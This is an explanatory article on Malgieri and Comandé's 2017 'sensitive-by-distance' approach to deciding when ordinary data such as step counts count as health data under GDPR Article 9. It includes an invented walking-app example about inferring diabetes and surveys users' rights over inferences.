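# Sensitive-by-distance: Malgieri and Comandé on ordinary data that can reveal health

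## The legal question the article addresses

*Sensitive-by-distance* is an article by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé about the boundary between health data and other personal data in European Union law. It was published in *Information & Communications Technology Law* in September 2017 (volume 26, issue 3, pages 229 to 249), with the subtitle "quasi-health data in the algorithmic era". Quasi-health data are data that do not appear to be about health but can be used to infer a person's health, such as a log of daily walks or a diary of meals. Paul Quinn, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Malgieri restated the 2017 approach in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2022) and placed it within the wider law on sensitive data.

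The European Union adopted that law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The article came out between those dates, while makers of fitness apps were still working out how the new rules would affect them.

### Personal data, controllers and the special categories

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't include a name. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use some means of singling them out, given the cost and time required and the technology available. A step log tied to a phone's serial number will usually count as personal data.

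Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a fitness app, this is normally the company behind it. But the Article 29 Working Party (2017), then the EU's advisory body of national data protection authorities, noted in a letter on health apps that a developer may be a controller, a processor (a firm that handles data on someone else's behalf) or both at once, with different duties in each role.

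Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits, by default, the processing of personal data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. These are the special categories of data, or sensitive data. The EU's legislators justified the stricter treatment in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. They cited the risk to fundamental rights, including the risk of discrimination based on health status.

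Quinn and Malgieri trace the inclusion of health on this list to the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and then to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced. The Directive let member states add their own categories. The GDPR does not, although member states may still attach further conditions to the use of genetic, biometric and health data. Because the list is now closed, new kinds of data can gain the stronger protection only through a broad reading of the existing categories.

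### How far the definition of health data reaches

Under Article 4(15), data count as concerning health if they relate to someone's physical or mental health and "reveal information about his or her health status". Records of the care a person has received are included. Under Recital 35, this covers past, present and future health status. Its examples are details a patient supplies when registering for care, a number that identifies someone for health purposes, the results of tests on the body or samples from it, and any information on disease, disability, disease risk, medical history, treatment or physiological state.

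The recital is important for apps because it lists disease risk and covers information from any source. A person therefore need not be ill for data about them to be health data, and a wristband can produce such data just as a hospital can.

The wording of Article 9 broadens the list further. It covers data "revealing" political opinions, which could include a record of donations that states no opinion. For health, the article uses the word "concerning", but Article 4(15) defines data concerning health partly by what they reveal. This makes it hard to read the word more narrowly, as covering only data whose subject is health. Quinn and Malgieri treat both words as signs of a context-based definition, which depends on what the data could show in the circumstances and gives little weight to what the controller intends.

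A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification, and Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is identification. A company that keeps holiday pictures in an album is therefore outside the ban. The drafters set no such conditions for health data, so on Quinn and Malgieri's reading, a company can hold health data even if it has no interest in anyone's health.

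Neither the article nor the recital settles how much the data must reveal, or how reliably. Almost any information about a person's habits reveals a little about their health. Quinn and Malgieri call the amount revealed the "degree of revelation" and note that the definition could cover an enormous range of data, depending on where one sets the required degree. In 2017 a controller had mainly the text and some guidance from regulators, though courts have since had to decide how far indirect information counts.

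### What changes once data count as health data

The *M Health Code of Conduct final draft* (2017), a proposed EU code for makers of health apps, includes a reminder that data protection law applies to personal data both inside and outside the special categories. Controllers must meet more requirements for special-category data, starting with the legal ground for processing.

A controller needs one of six grounds in Article 6 to process ordinary personal data. A fitness company might rely on contract if it cannot deliver its service without processing step counts. Or it might rely on its legitimate interests, provided that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh them; Recital 47 mentions direct marketing as an interest that may qualify. If the same step counts are health data, the company needs both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2), whose exceptions do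 not include legitimate interests or an ordinary contract with a customer.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, a short summary of the provision, gives the exceptions as follows:

- explicit consent
- obligations in employment, social security and social protection
- vital interests
- the activities of certain non-profit bodies
- data that the person has manifestly made public
- legal claims
- substantial public interest
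- health or social care
- public health
- research, statistics and public archives

A commercial app can use few of these. Several depend on a specific EU or national law, and others apply only in settings such as a clinic or a court case. Quinn and Malgieri therefore observe that explicit consent may be the only basis available to controllers outside health care and scientific research.

Explicit consent requires a separate, clear act by which a person agrees to a particular use of sensitive data. It used to be much harder to obtain than ordinary consent. Under the 1995 Directive, a controller could infer ordinary consent from behaviour, such as continuing to use a website after a notice, while national laws on health data often required a signed form. The GDPR has narrowed the gap. Ordinary consent now also requires an affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes no longer count, and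 explicit consent need not be in writing. Quinn and Malgieri conclude that online the remaining difference can shrink to one more pop-up, which users may click away like any other. They are probably right about how users will respond, but a company that has to ask for explicit consent must at least tell users that it is handling data about their health, and it has no fallback if they refuse.

The further duties are more demanding, and they were new in 2018. Quinn and Malgieri point out that before then, a controller that had cleared the first barrier could treat sensitive data much like any other. Under the GDPR, a controller that processes special categories on a large scale must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to the people concerned and the measures to address those risks. It must also appoint a data protection officer to oversee compliance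 if such processing is among its core activities. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large scale", but the operator of an app with hundreds of thousands of users would struggle to argue that its processing doesn't qualify.

Health data is also subject to stricter limits on automated decisions, which software makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Suppose an insurer lets a program set premiums from step counts. If the step counts are ordinary data, the insurer could argue that the decision is necessary for the contract, but it can't use that argument if they are health data. Article 22(4) of the European Union's regulation then allows the decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of law, and in either case the controller must have suitable safeguards in place. Quinn and Malgieri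 mention explicit consent as the only exception.

So a controller that wrongly treats sensitive data as ordinary usually lacks a valid exception for processing it. It may also have skipped the assessment, and it may be making decisions that the law forbids.

### The Working Party's three cases

The most detailed guidance available to Malgieri and Comandé on what counts as health data dated from before the GDPR. Covington's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Health Data* (2015) explains that the 1995 Directive protected health data without clearly defining them. This left the makers of step counters and heart rate monitors unsure whether their data qualified. The European Commission asked the Working Party for help, and on 5 February 2015 the Working Party replied with a letter and an annex that described three cases in which data from lifestyle and wellbeing apps are health data.

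The first category is plainly medical data. Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Scope of Health Data* gives the annex's main example as data generated in a professional medical context. A diagnosis in an app provided by a hospital is therefore health data, whatever else happens to it.

The next category is raw sensor data that someone can use, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's actual health status or health risk, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion yet.

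The last case covers the conclusions themselves, whether or not they are accurate. If an app tells its user that they run a high risk of diabetes, that statement is health data even if it rests on a wholly unreliable calculation. The rule makes sense given the law's purpose, since an employer or insurer can act on a false health score as easily as on a true one.

A controller can apply the first and last of these fairly easily, because it knows whether it works in a medical setting and whether it produces health scores. Sensor data are harder to classify because whether they qualify depends on what someone could do with them. The answer can change quickly, as it does with a step-counting app.

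According to Hunton & Williams' *Article 29 Working Party Clarifications on the Scope of Health Data* (2015), the Working Party gave the steps an app counts during a single walk as an example of data that are not health data, provided the app cannot combine the count with anything else. The Working Party required a demonstrable relationship between the data and the capacity to determine some aspect of a person's health, and one walk does not supply it. Covington says that a week of step counts may not be health data, but several years of them could be. van Kolfschooten, in *mHealth power paradox*, likewise gives average step counts as information that may become health data when monitoring goes on for longer. Neither can say exactly when this happens, because the annex sets no period.

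Step counts can become health data when they are combined with other data, as well as over time. Height and weight are innocuous enough by themselves, but if the app also asks for them, calculates a body mass index and uses it with the step count to assess the risk of disease, the Working Party regarded the whole operation as processing health data. Passing the counts to another firm that already knows more about the user can have the same effect, particularly for profiling or direct marketing. Out-Law (2015) quotes the Working Party as saying that "Raw, relatively low privacy impact personal data can quickly change into health data".

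Quinn and Malgieri single out the sensor-data case as showing the problem with a purely context-based definition. As more household objects and wearable devices collect measurements, more data count as raw sensor data, and as datasets become easier to combine, more of them can support a conclusion about health. Requiring a demonstrable relationship excludes pure speculation, but it leaves unclear whether a controller should consider its own abilities or those of any firm that might obtain the data, and how much effort it should assume.

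One way around this is to look at how the data are used. In the draft code for health apps, footstep data are lifestyle data in some uses and health data in others, such as when the app stores them to evaluate the user's health. This test is much easier to apply, since a company knows what it is doing with its data. But it misses a company that collects years of footsteps without planning to evaluate anyone's health and later sells them. In April 2017 the Working Party asked the drafters to re-evaluate their section on health and lifestyle data in the light of the GDPR, Recital 35 and the 2015 annex. The wording of a test for footsteps was therefore still under discussion only months before Malgieri and Comandé published.

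Practice since then does not settle the point either. The NHS, Britain's public health service, states in the privacy policy of its Active 10 walking app that it processes special category data, such as information about the user's health. (The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same list of special categories in Article 9(1) as the EU's.) But the policy also lists the user's NHS number, and Recital 35 includes a number that identifies someone for health purposes among its examples of health data. The "special category" label might therefore be correct even if step counts were ordinary data.

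### Self-tracking apps and the gap in the law

Malgieri and Comandé set their article in the age of "Quantified-Self" apps. The name comes from a group that Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, two former editors of *Wired* magazine, founded in 2008 for people who record their own lives in numbers. The habit spread far beyond that group, according to Karanasiou and Kang's *My Quantified Self, my FitBit and I* (2016), which cites a 2013 estimate that 60% of adults in the United States were tracking their weight, diet and exercise. Users collect the data willingly and often share them, but the companies store them centrally, out of the users' control. Safeguards at the time were uneven. Karanasiou and Kang cite a 2015 review of apps in the British health service's accredited library, which found that 28% of those reviewed had no privacy policy.

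This is awkward for a law with two classes of data. A controller has to know the class before it starts processing, because it must first obtain explicit consent and assess the risks. But a step count, sleep record or food diary can change class later, even though the existing entries stay the same. This can happen when the record grows longer, when the company acquires another dataset, or when someone finds a new way to predict illness from old measurements. Calling all such data health data from the start would bring nearly every lifestyle app under Article 9, including apps whose data could never reveal much. Treating the data as ordinary until someone draws a conclusion about health would ignore the Working Party's sensor-data case and protect people only after the inference the rules are meant to guard against.

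Malgieri and Comandé proposed judging ordinary data that can reveal health by both how directly its content concerns health and how much effort it would take to infer a person's health from it at a given time.

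## How to judge how close data are to health data

Malgieri and Comandé use the term intrinsic sensitiveness for how directly the content of data concerns health, and computational distance for the scientific, economic and technical effort needed to infer health from them. The abstract of the 2017 article describes intrinsic sensitiveness as static and computational distance as dynamic. For example, the content of a blood test always directly concerns health, while the effort needed to infer health from a step count changes with the tools and other data available. A controller can therefore assess intrinsic sensitiveness once for each kind of data it holds, but must keep reassessing computational distance.

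### Step one: what the data are about

Quinn and Malgieri place examples of data on a spectrum of intrinsic sensitiveness. Diagnoses, blood pressure and blood readings are intrinsically sensitive because they describe the condition of a person's body. Sleep and waking times and calendar appointments relate strongly to health without describing it. Quinn and Malgieri treat height as unrelated to health conditions, even though it is a measurement of the body. They do not regard a person's diet, daily exercise or local air pollution as intrinsically sensitive, and they give hours spent on social networks as an example of data that have nothing to do with health.

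Malgieri and Comandé attach no scores to these examples, and a controller will find some categories too coarse. A calendar can contain both "oncology, 10.30" and "lunch with Anna", so it makes more sense to classify fields or entries than whole datasets.

Intrinsic sensitiveness can also change a little, despite its name. Sleep times seem strongly related to health partly because researchers have found that they are. But the 2022 definition counts scientific effort as part of computational distance, so a new medical finding could move the same data on both scales. The simplest way to avoid counting the finding twice is to judge content by what an ordinary reader would learn from it, and to leave anything that depends on research for step two.

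Quinn and Malgieri take an example from a 2017 Italian court case, a periodic payment that the Italian state makes to people injured by vaccination or to their parents. They list receipt of this payment among data unrelated to health, since on its face it is about money. But anyone who knows which law the payment comes under can tell that a vaccine injured the recipient or the recipient's child. Data can therefore score very low on health content and still reveal health information through one easy inference.

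### Step two: how much effort the inference would take

Lawyers had long argued that the sensitivity of data depends on context. Quinn and Malgieri cite Simitis, who wanted every assessment to consider the interests of the controller and likely recipients, the aims and conditions of the processing, and the possible consequences for the people concerned. Computational distance covers only the part of this context that makes health information easier or harder to infer.

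The controller first needs to decide which health conditions to measure the distance to. Step counts may be close to a mobility problem but far from hepatitis, so a single distance to "health" would mean little. For each condition, the controller then estimates its computational capacity, meaning the technology, data and resources available for inferring it. The 2017 abstract divides these into objective and subjective factors.

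The objective factors are the state of data retrieval technology at the time, the availability of accessory data, and the legal limits on processing. For example, retrieval technology has improved so that a language model can now read and code free-text food diaries for thousands of users at little cost, work that companies once had to pay people to do.

Accessory data are other data that make an inference possible when combined with the data at hand. SMIT's *Does it hurt* (2024), a policy brief from a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, considers location data that show regular visits to a maternity hospital. The visits could mean that the person is pregnant or that they work there, and a staff list would show which. Accessory data can thus weaken an inference as well as strengthen it, and a controller should look for data that could do either.

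The potential sources go well beyond the controller's own files. Quinn and Malgieri include freely available online data, such as social media posts, as well as genealogical databases, movement records and potentially electronic health records. Schneble, Elger and Shaw (2020) argue that linking data on this scale could turn non-health data into health data, and they would broaden the notion of health data to include indirect, inferred and "invisible" health data. The distance approach starts from the same premise, but under it some data can still be too far from health to count as health data.

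The legal limits are harder to apply. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), a case about identifying website visitors from their internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that an operator is not reasonably likely to use a means of identification that the law prohibits. By the same reasoning, if an app company cannot lawfully obtain a pharmacy's records, those records do not bring its step counts closer to health data. But this reasoning becomes circular if the controller counts Article 9 itself as a legal limit, because the ban on processing health data makes it harder to infer health from the data, the data then look further from health, and the ban no longer covers them. The controller should leave Article 9 out of the calculation and count only other obstacles, such as medical confidentiality, though even those do not reduce what the data would reveal after a leak.

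The subjective factors are the particular controller's money, staff and use of accessory data. Accessory data appear in both lists, first as what is generally available and then as what this controller uses. According to the abstract, a controller's ability to invest in data mining counts as well as its actual efforts, so a wealthy company cannot make its data more distant simply by leaving them unanalysed.

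On this basis, Quinn and Malgieri describe the distance between daily diet and health status as small and the distance between hours on social media and future health as larger. They give no figures for either.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a walking app has 100,000 users, of whom 8,000 have diabetes. If the company picked 10,000 users at random, about 800 would have diabetes. The company trains a model on step counts alone, and the model flags 10,000 users, of whom 1,200 have diabetes. The company then trains a second model on step counts linked to records of what the users buy. This model also flags 10,000 users, of whom 5,500 have diabetes.

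| Data used | Users flagged | Flagged users with diabetes | Share of flagged users with diabetes | Share of all 8,000 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 10% |
| Step counts | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 15% |
| Purchase records | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Step counts and purchase records | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% | 69% |

The company can learn little about any one person from step counts alone. A user the model flags has a 12% chance of having diabetes, compared with 8% for users overall, and the model misses 6,800 of the 8,000 people who have it. When the company adds the purchase records, a flagged user is more likely than not to have diabetes.

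Suppose two controllers hold identical step counts. One is a start-up that owns only the app. To reach 55%, it would have to find someone willing to sell purchase records, establish that it may lawfully combine them with its own data, match the two sets of customers and hire an analyst. The other is a supermarket chain that offers the app to members of its loyalty scheme. It already has their purchases under the same customer numbers, so it needs only the analyst. Because the inference takes the supermarket much less effort, the step counts are closer to health data when the supermarket holds them, even if it never trains the model.

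The supermarket can find 4,000 people with diabetes from purchase records alone, and another 1,500 by adding the app's step counts. If it could find 5,400 from purchases alone, the step counts would add only 100, and it would be odd to say that they had moved closer to being health data. A controller that tests a combination of datasets should also test each one separately, or it may label the wrong dataset as health data.

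### Measuring the distance with a predictor

A controller with real users does not know in advance how many people a model would find. Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, suggests a way to find out, although for a different legal question. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller that wants to reuse data for a new purpose may have to assess whether that purpose is compatible with the old one, partly by considering whether the data include special categories. Biega argues that a careful controller should look beyond the labels on its data and ask whether someone could predict sensitive facts from them, and whether the new processing would make such predictions more accurate. As an example, Biega cites 2008 research by Narayanan and Shmatikov showing that film ratings can be used to predict sexual orientation.

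Biega suggests training a predictor for each special category. For the walking app, the company would ask a sample of users whether they have diabetes, train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. It would then repeat this with each accessory dataset it holds or could obtain, and record the resources each attempt required.

The method requires knowing the true health status of the people in the sample. Biega proposes that users donate such data or report them voluntarily, but volunteers may differ from other users, and some people with diabetes do not know that they have it. To find out whether its step counts are close to health data, the company also has to collect actual health data, which for most commercial apps requires asking for explicit consent.

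A successful predictor is also much better evidence about distance than a failed one. If a model works, the distance is at most the effort that went into building it, but if it fails, a larger team or a newer method might still succeed.

The most familiar measure of accuracy, the percentage of all users a model classifies correctly, is misleading here. The model that uses step counts alone is correct for 84.4% of users, but labelling everyone as not having diabetes would be correct for 92%. The model that also uses purchases is correct for 93%, only one percentage point more, yet it finds 5,500 people with diabetes. The shares in the table are far more informative because they show how much a flag reveals about a person and how many people with the condition the model finds.

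The result also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the users. Suppose the company applies the combined model to 100,000 younger users, of whom only 2,000 have diabetes, and the error rates stay the same. The model would correctly flag about 1,375 people and wrongly flag about 4,800, so only 22% of flagged users would have diabetes, compared with 55% before. A controller therefore cannot simply use an accuracy figure from a study of hospital patients, among whom the condition is much more common.

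The base rate is also the minimum a prediction has to beat. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), discussing anonymised data, argues that the GDPR supports the general idea of comparing an inference with a baseline. For the walking app, the overall rate of 8% is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since the company probably knows its users' ages. If age alone would produce a group in which 12% have diabetes, the step counts have added nothing.

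*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), which deals with artificial records that imitate real ones, warns that treating general inferences as personal data may confuse statistical accuracy with a breach of privacy. The higher rate of diabetes among people who walk little is a fact about a population, and its accuracy doesn't make it personal data. But the paper also describes a model, trained on other people's health data, whose predictions change the price of one man's insurance, and it accepts that the output then arguably relates to him. So a controller should measure what the model predicts about individual users, particularly if someone will act on it. Neither of these papers is about Article 9, and they help more with choosing the right comparison than with the legal classification.

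Distance also depends on cost, because accuracy does not measure effort. Suppose, again with invented figures, that linking the purchase records would cost the start-up €50,000 and the supermarket €5,000. Each would correctly flag 4,300 more people than with step counts alone, at about €11.60 per additional person for the start-up and €1.20 for the supermarket. Both reach the same accuracy, but the data are further from health data for the start-up because it must spend more.

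A controller could turn this into an estimate by fixing the reliability it considers relevant and then finding the lawful method that reaches it with the fewest resources. This procedure extends the approach, since neither the 2017 abstract nor the 2022 restatement contains a formula. Biega concludes that the compatibility assessment cannot be fully automated and that such measurements should serve as supporting evidence for whoever makes the decision. It makes sense to treat the controller's estimate the same way.

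### Problems with applying the test

Data can change class over time, so an assessment made today may soon be out of date. Quinn and Malgieri argue that the assessment should give fair consideration to likely future developments. A controller can do this for a feature it already plans to build or a dataset it is negotiating to buy. Discoveries are harder to anticipate, and Quinn and Malgieri acknowledge that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large datasets, can turn up correlations that nobody expected. A controller can at least repeat the assessment at fixed intervals and whenever it acquires a new dataset or adopts a new method.

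The classification also differs between controllers, which makes it hard for users to know how the law protects their data. If the start-up sells its step counts to the supermarket, they may become health data when the supermarket receives them. It is reasonable for the company that can infer more to have heavier duties. But the start-up's lack of money does not protect its users if it publishes the data or stores them carelessly, because a more capable company could then infer users' health from them. Quinn and Malgieri raise this danger and count the abilities of "other potential data controllers" as part of the context. The objective factors therefore have to act as a check on the subjective ones, although the abstract gives no rule for when they conflict.

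A controller may not know how close its data are to health data. To judge this, it would have to know what other data exist, which of them it could obtain and what current methods can do with them. Quinn and Malgieri concede that this analysis burdens even companies whose data turn out not to be sensitive, that it becomes more demanding every year, and that it may push controllers to treat data as sensitive just in case.

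Malgieri and Comandé quote a partial reply from earlier work by Václav Janeček and Malgieri, who proposed holding a party responsible when its data are reasonably likely to reveal sensitive information, given the knowledge and technology "normally available to a person in a similar position". Under this standard, a fitness company could not excuse itself by saying it had never checked whether its data could reveal health, if other fitness companies would know. But it would not have to anticipate a technique known only to a few specialists. The standard is easier to meet and enforce than a duty to know everything, but it works only if a "similar position" includes holding similar data. Otherwise a supermarket with ten years of purchase records could compare itself with start-ups that have none.

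Neither the abstract nor the restatement gives a unit of distance or a cut-off, which is the most serious difficulty. The standard Quinn and Malgieri proposed in 2022, what is reasonably foreseeable, has no numerical threshold either. In one of their hypothetical examples, a postcode indicates a 50% chance that a person belongs to an ethnic minority. They say this is not enough to conclude with reasonable certainty that the person does, although it may be enough for marketing or insurance. If a controller applied that view to the walking app, the combined model at 55% would be a borderline case, and step counts alone, at 12%, would fall well short. Yet an insurer could still profit from charging more to all 10,000 users flagged by their step counts, of whom 1,200 have diabetes and 8,800 do not.

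A year after the original article, Schneider and Comandé argued in *Regulatory Challenges of Data Mining* (2018) that data mining challenges the distinction between sensitive and non-sensitive data, and that the GDPR only partly addresses this. The distance approach helps with part of the problem because a controller can use it to rank data without an agreed unit of distance: linked step counts are closer to health than unlinked ones, and diet is closer than hours on social media. But Article 9 either applies or it doesn't, so the controller still has to decide where on the ranking it starts to apply and be able to defend that decision.

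## What protection follows once data are judged close

The stricter rules for health data do little to show users what a company has inferred about them. In the abstract of *Sensitive-by-distance*, Malgieri and Comandé describe an increasing loss of "legibility", a person's ability to understand what others do with, and infer from, their health data. They propose using existing GDPR rights, including access to data, information about the logic of automated decisions, and data portability.

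Companies have become better at understanding their users. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The data will see you now* (2020) describes how people's health becomes "legible" to many actors as more of daily life is recorded as data. For example, a supermarket could suspect that a customer has diabetes before the customer does.

### Access to data and inferences

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a user can ask a company whether it processes data about them and request a copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, where it got them and who receives them. A user of the walking app could expect to receive their step log, height and weight, and any diabetes risk score the company has given them. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), note that the Article 29 Working Party took the right of access to cover inferred data, including profiles a company builds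 itself.

But a user who doesn't know that a score exists has little reason to ask for it. Article 13 requires companies to inform people when they collect data from them, and Article 14 when they obtain data from elsewhere. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that a company that calculated a score itself could avoid both duties, because it had neither collected the score from the user nor obtained it from a third party. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since confirmed, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that data a controller generates itself fall under Article 14. The company must therefore normally tell users about the score, but it may name only a category of data and can still rely on exceptions such as disproportionate effort.

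The right of access works less well for data that are close to health but have not yet been analysed. If the supermarket in the earlier example never trains its model, a user who requests access will receive their steps and purchases but no prediction, because none exists. Article 15 does not require a company to list what it could infer.

### The logic of automated decisions

A user can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that this right applies only to the fully automated, serious decisions that Article 22 covers. A user can ask for the logic if an insurer's program raises a premium because of step counts, but an app that uses the same counts to suggest a longer walk probably doesn't owe the user that explanation.

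In 2017 lawyers disagreed about how much the company had to explain. Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, but only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of it, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that the GDPR gives only a limited "right to be informed". Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right is not illusory, even though no single provision is called a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, read the regulators' guidance as requiring information about how a system works in general. This matters in practice because an insurer could meet that requirement by saying that activity and age affect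 premiums, without saying why it raised this user's premium.

Malgieri and Comandé took the opposite side in a companion article, *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), published two months after *Sensitive-by-distance*. They were concerned with algorithms that set insurance prices, decide mortgage applications or exploit consumers' weaknesses, and that the people affected often don't know about or can't understand. With machine learning, they added, even the controller may not understand how its algorithm reaches a decision. The right to legibility covers decisions based on any personal data, no matter how close the data are to health. The companion article argues more fully for one of the remedies that *Sensitive-by-distance* proposes.

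In January 2025, *The explanation dialogues* still described the right to an explanation as the subject of intense academic debate. A month later, the Court of Justice decided the case of CK, a customer in Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

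The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if its system is complicated, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot simply send a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible.

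The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. An insurer might tell a walker that it would have charged them the standard premium if they had averaged 6,000 steps a day instead of 4,000. The walker could then check the step count and contest the decision, but would still not know whether people who walk 4,000 steps are more likely to fall ill.

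Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This must be done case by case, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A fitness company therefore cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its model secret, but a user may need to bring a complaint and may still see only part of the information.

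Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls the judgment an unexpected resolution that "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation. The judgment does settle that the right exists for automated decisions. The Court also placed the duty to explain on the firm that had calculated the score, even though the phone operator had refused the contract. A fitness company that scores its users for an insurer could have the same duty. But the judgment interprets the right only for decisions under Article 22, so it doesn't entitle a user to a comparable explanation when their inferred diabetes risk only determines which recipes the app recommends.

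### Portability

Under Article 20, a user can obtain the data they have provided in a machine-readable format and move them to another company. The right applies when the first company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Regulators count data that a device records about its wearer as "provided", so the walking app would have to hand over the step log. It would not have to hand over the diabetes score, because the right does not cover inferred data.

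Portability can indirectly help with legibility. A user could take several years of step counts to an independent service and find out what they reveal, including inferences the original company has never drawn. But a user who moves the log to the supermarket's app in return for loyalty points also lets the supermarket link it to their purchases. Users can control where the log goes, but they need to know what the recipient could do with it.

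### Degrees of distance and a yes-or-no rule

Malgieri and Comandé's abstract does not propose protection that gets stronger as data get closer to health, even though distance is a matter of degree. The rights they name there apply to all personal data, so a user can request a copy of a step log however close it is to health.

This makes the remedies useful when the classification is uncertain, since a user can ask for their step counts before anyone settles whether they are health data. The distance test therefore does little to determine who has these rights. Its main legal effect is still to help decide whether Article 9 applies. Companies on either side of that threshold face very different duties, even if what their data reveal differs only slightly.

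Other parts of the GDPR do set requirements that vary with risk. Article 32, for example, requires security measures appropriate to the risk. A controller could use its estimate of distance to choose these measures, deleting step logs sooner or keeping them apart from purchase records as health becomes easier to infer. This would reduce the danger to users before the data reach the threshold, but it extends the approach.

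Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, goes further, proposing to regulate data according to harm and risk instead of sensitive categories. Under this approach, using step counts to set insurance premiums could face stricter rules than using them to suggest a walk, whether or not they were health data. This avoids a sharp jump in protection at the boundary of Article 9. But companies and regulators would have to estimate harm, which is at least as hard to measure as distance and depends on uses that may not have been invented yet.

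### Weak rights over inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt object more broadly that the GDPR gives people much more control over the data they supply than over what companies infer from that data. They call inferences "economy class" personal data. The problem affects access and portability, and also the rights people would use once they had discovered an inference.

Under Article 16, a user can ask a company to correct inaccurate data. This is straightforward if the app has recorded the wrong height, but it is harder to show that a prediction of diabetes within ten years is wrong. The Working Party thought that a patient should be able to add information to a profile predicting heart disease. But Wachter and Mittelstadt read the Court's earlier case law as leaving the accuracy of such assessments mostly to other laws, such as those governing appeals against exam results or immigration decisions.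 Private companies often have no equivalent appeal procedure for their scores.

Deletion also has limits. A company may be able to keep an inference if it has another legal ground, and some scholars argue that the money it spent producing the inference should count in its favour. Wachter and Mittelstadt object that almost any business could make this argument, which would leave the right to deletion an "empty shell". Even if the company deletes the inference, a partner that has already received it may continue to use it. A user who objects to profiling for direct marketing can always stop it, but for other purposes the company may be able to show compelling grounds to continue.

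Wachter and Mittelstadt make an exception for inferences about special categories, where the balance shifts towards the individual. If a diabetes score is health data, the company cannot invoke legitimate interests to keep it after the user withdraws explicit consent. The distance approach would also bring the underlying step counts under Article 9, so the company could not invoke legitimate interests to keep the data from which it could recalculate the score.

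They propose a new "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify its choice of data, explain why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

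Under the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, an insurer that wanted to use the walking app's model based on steps alone would have to disclose that only 12% of the users the model flags have diabetes, and then justify charging all of them more. None of the three rights that Malgieri and Comandé name clearly requires this. Even after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can accurately explain how it reached a poor prediction and keep using it. The proposed right is the better remedy for people wrongly flagged because it concerns the quality of the prediction itself. But Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that legislators would have to reconcile it with trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

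### Restricting companies directly

All of these rights require individuals to act. A person with forty apps would have to send forty requests, understand the answers and pursue the companies that refused. Marks (2021), in *Emergent Medical Data*, would put more of the burden on companies. Emergent medical data are health information that AI infers from behaviour with no obvious connection to health, such as shopping or browsing. Marks, writing about the United States, doubts that notice and consent can control these inferences and recommends restrictions that apply even when users agree.

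Legislators could restrict the collection of digital traces, the records people leave when they use technology. Marks considers a complete ban too broad because it would prevent useful public health work and make it harder for platforms to detect harmful content. A narrower ban could protect crisis helplines, doctors' offices and private messages. A walking app cannot work without counting steps, so rules on collection would have to focus on the extra data it gathers.

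Another option is to license the algorithms. A company would have to state what its model is for, describe its risks and benefits, and submit it to safety and privacy tests. Legislators could reserve licences for bodies such as hospitals and public health agencies, or offer them to any company that passed the tests. Marks also considers treating the algorithms as medical devices, but warns that the US regulator's methods focus on physical injury and could miss discrimination or manipulation. Marks thinks regulators should rely less on a product's stated purpose, because a wellness app sold for relaxation or weight loss may also mine data.

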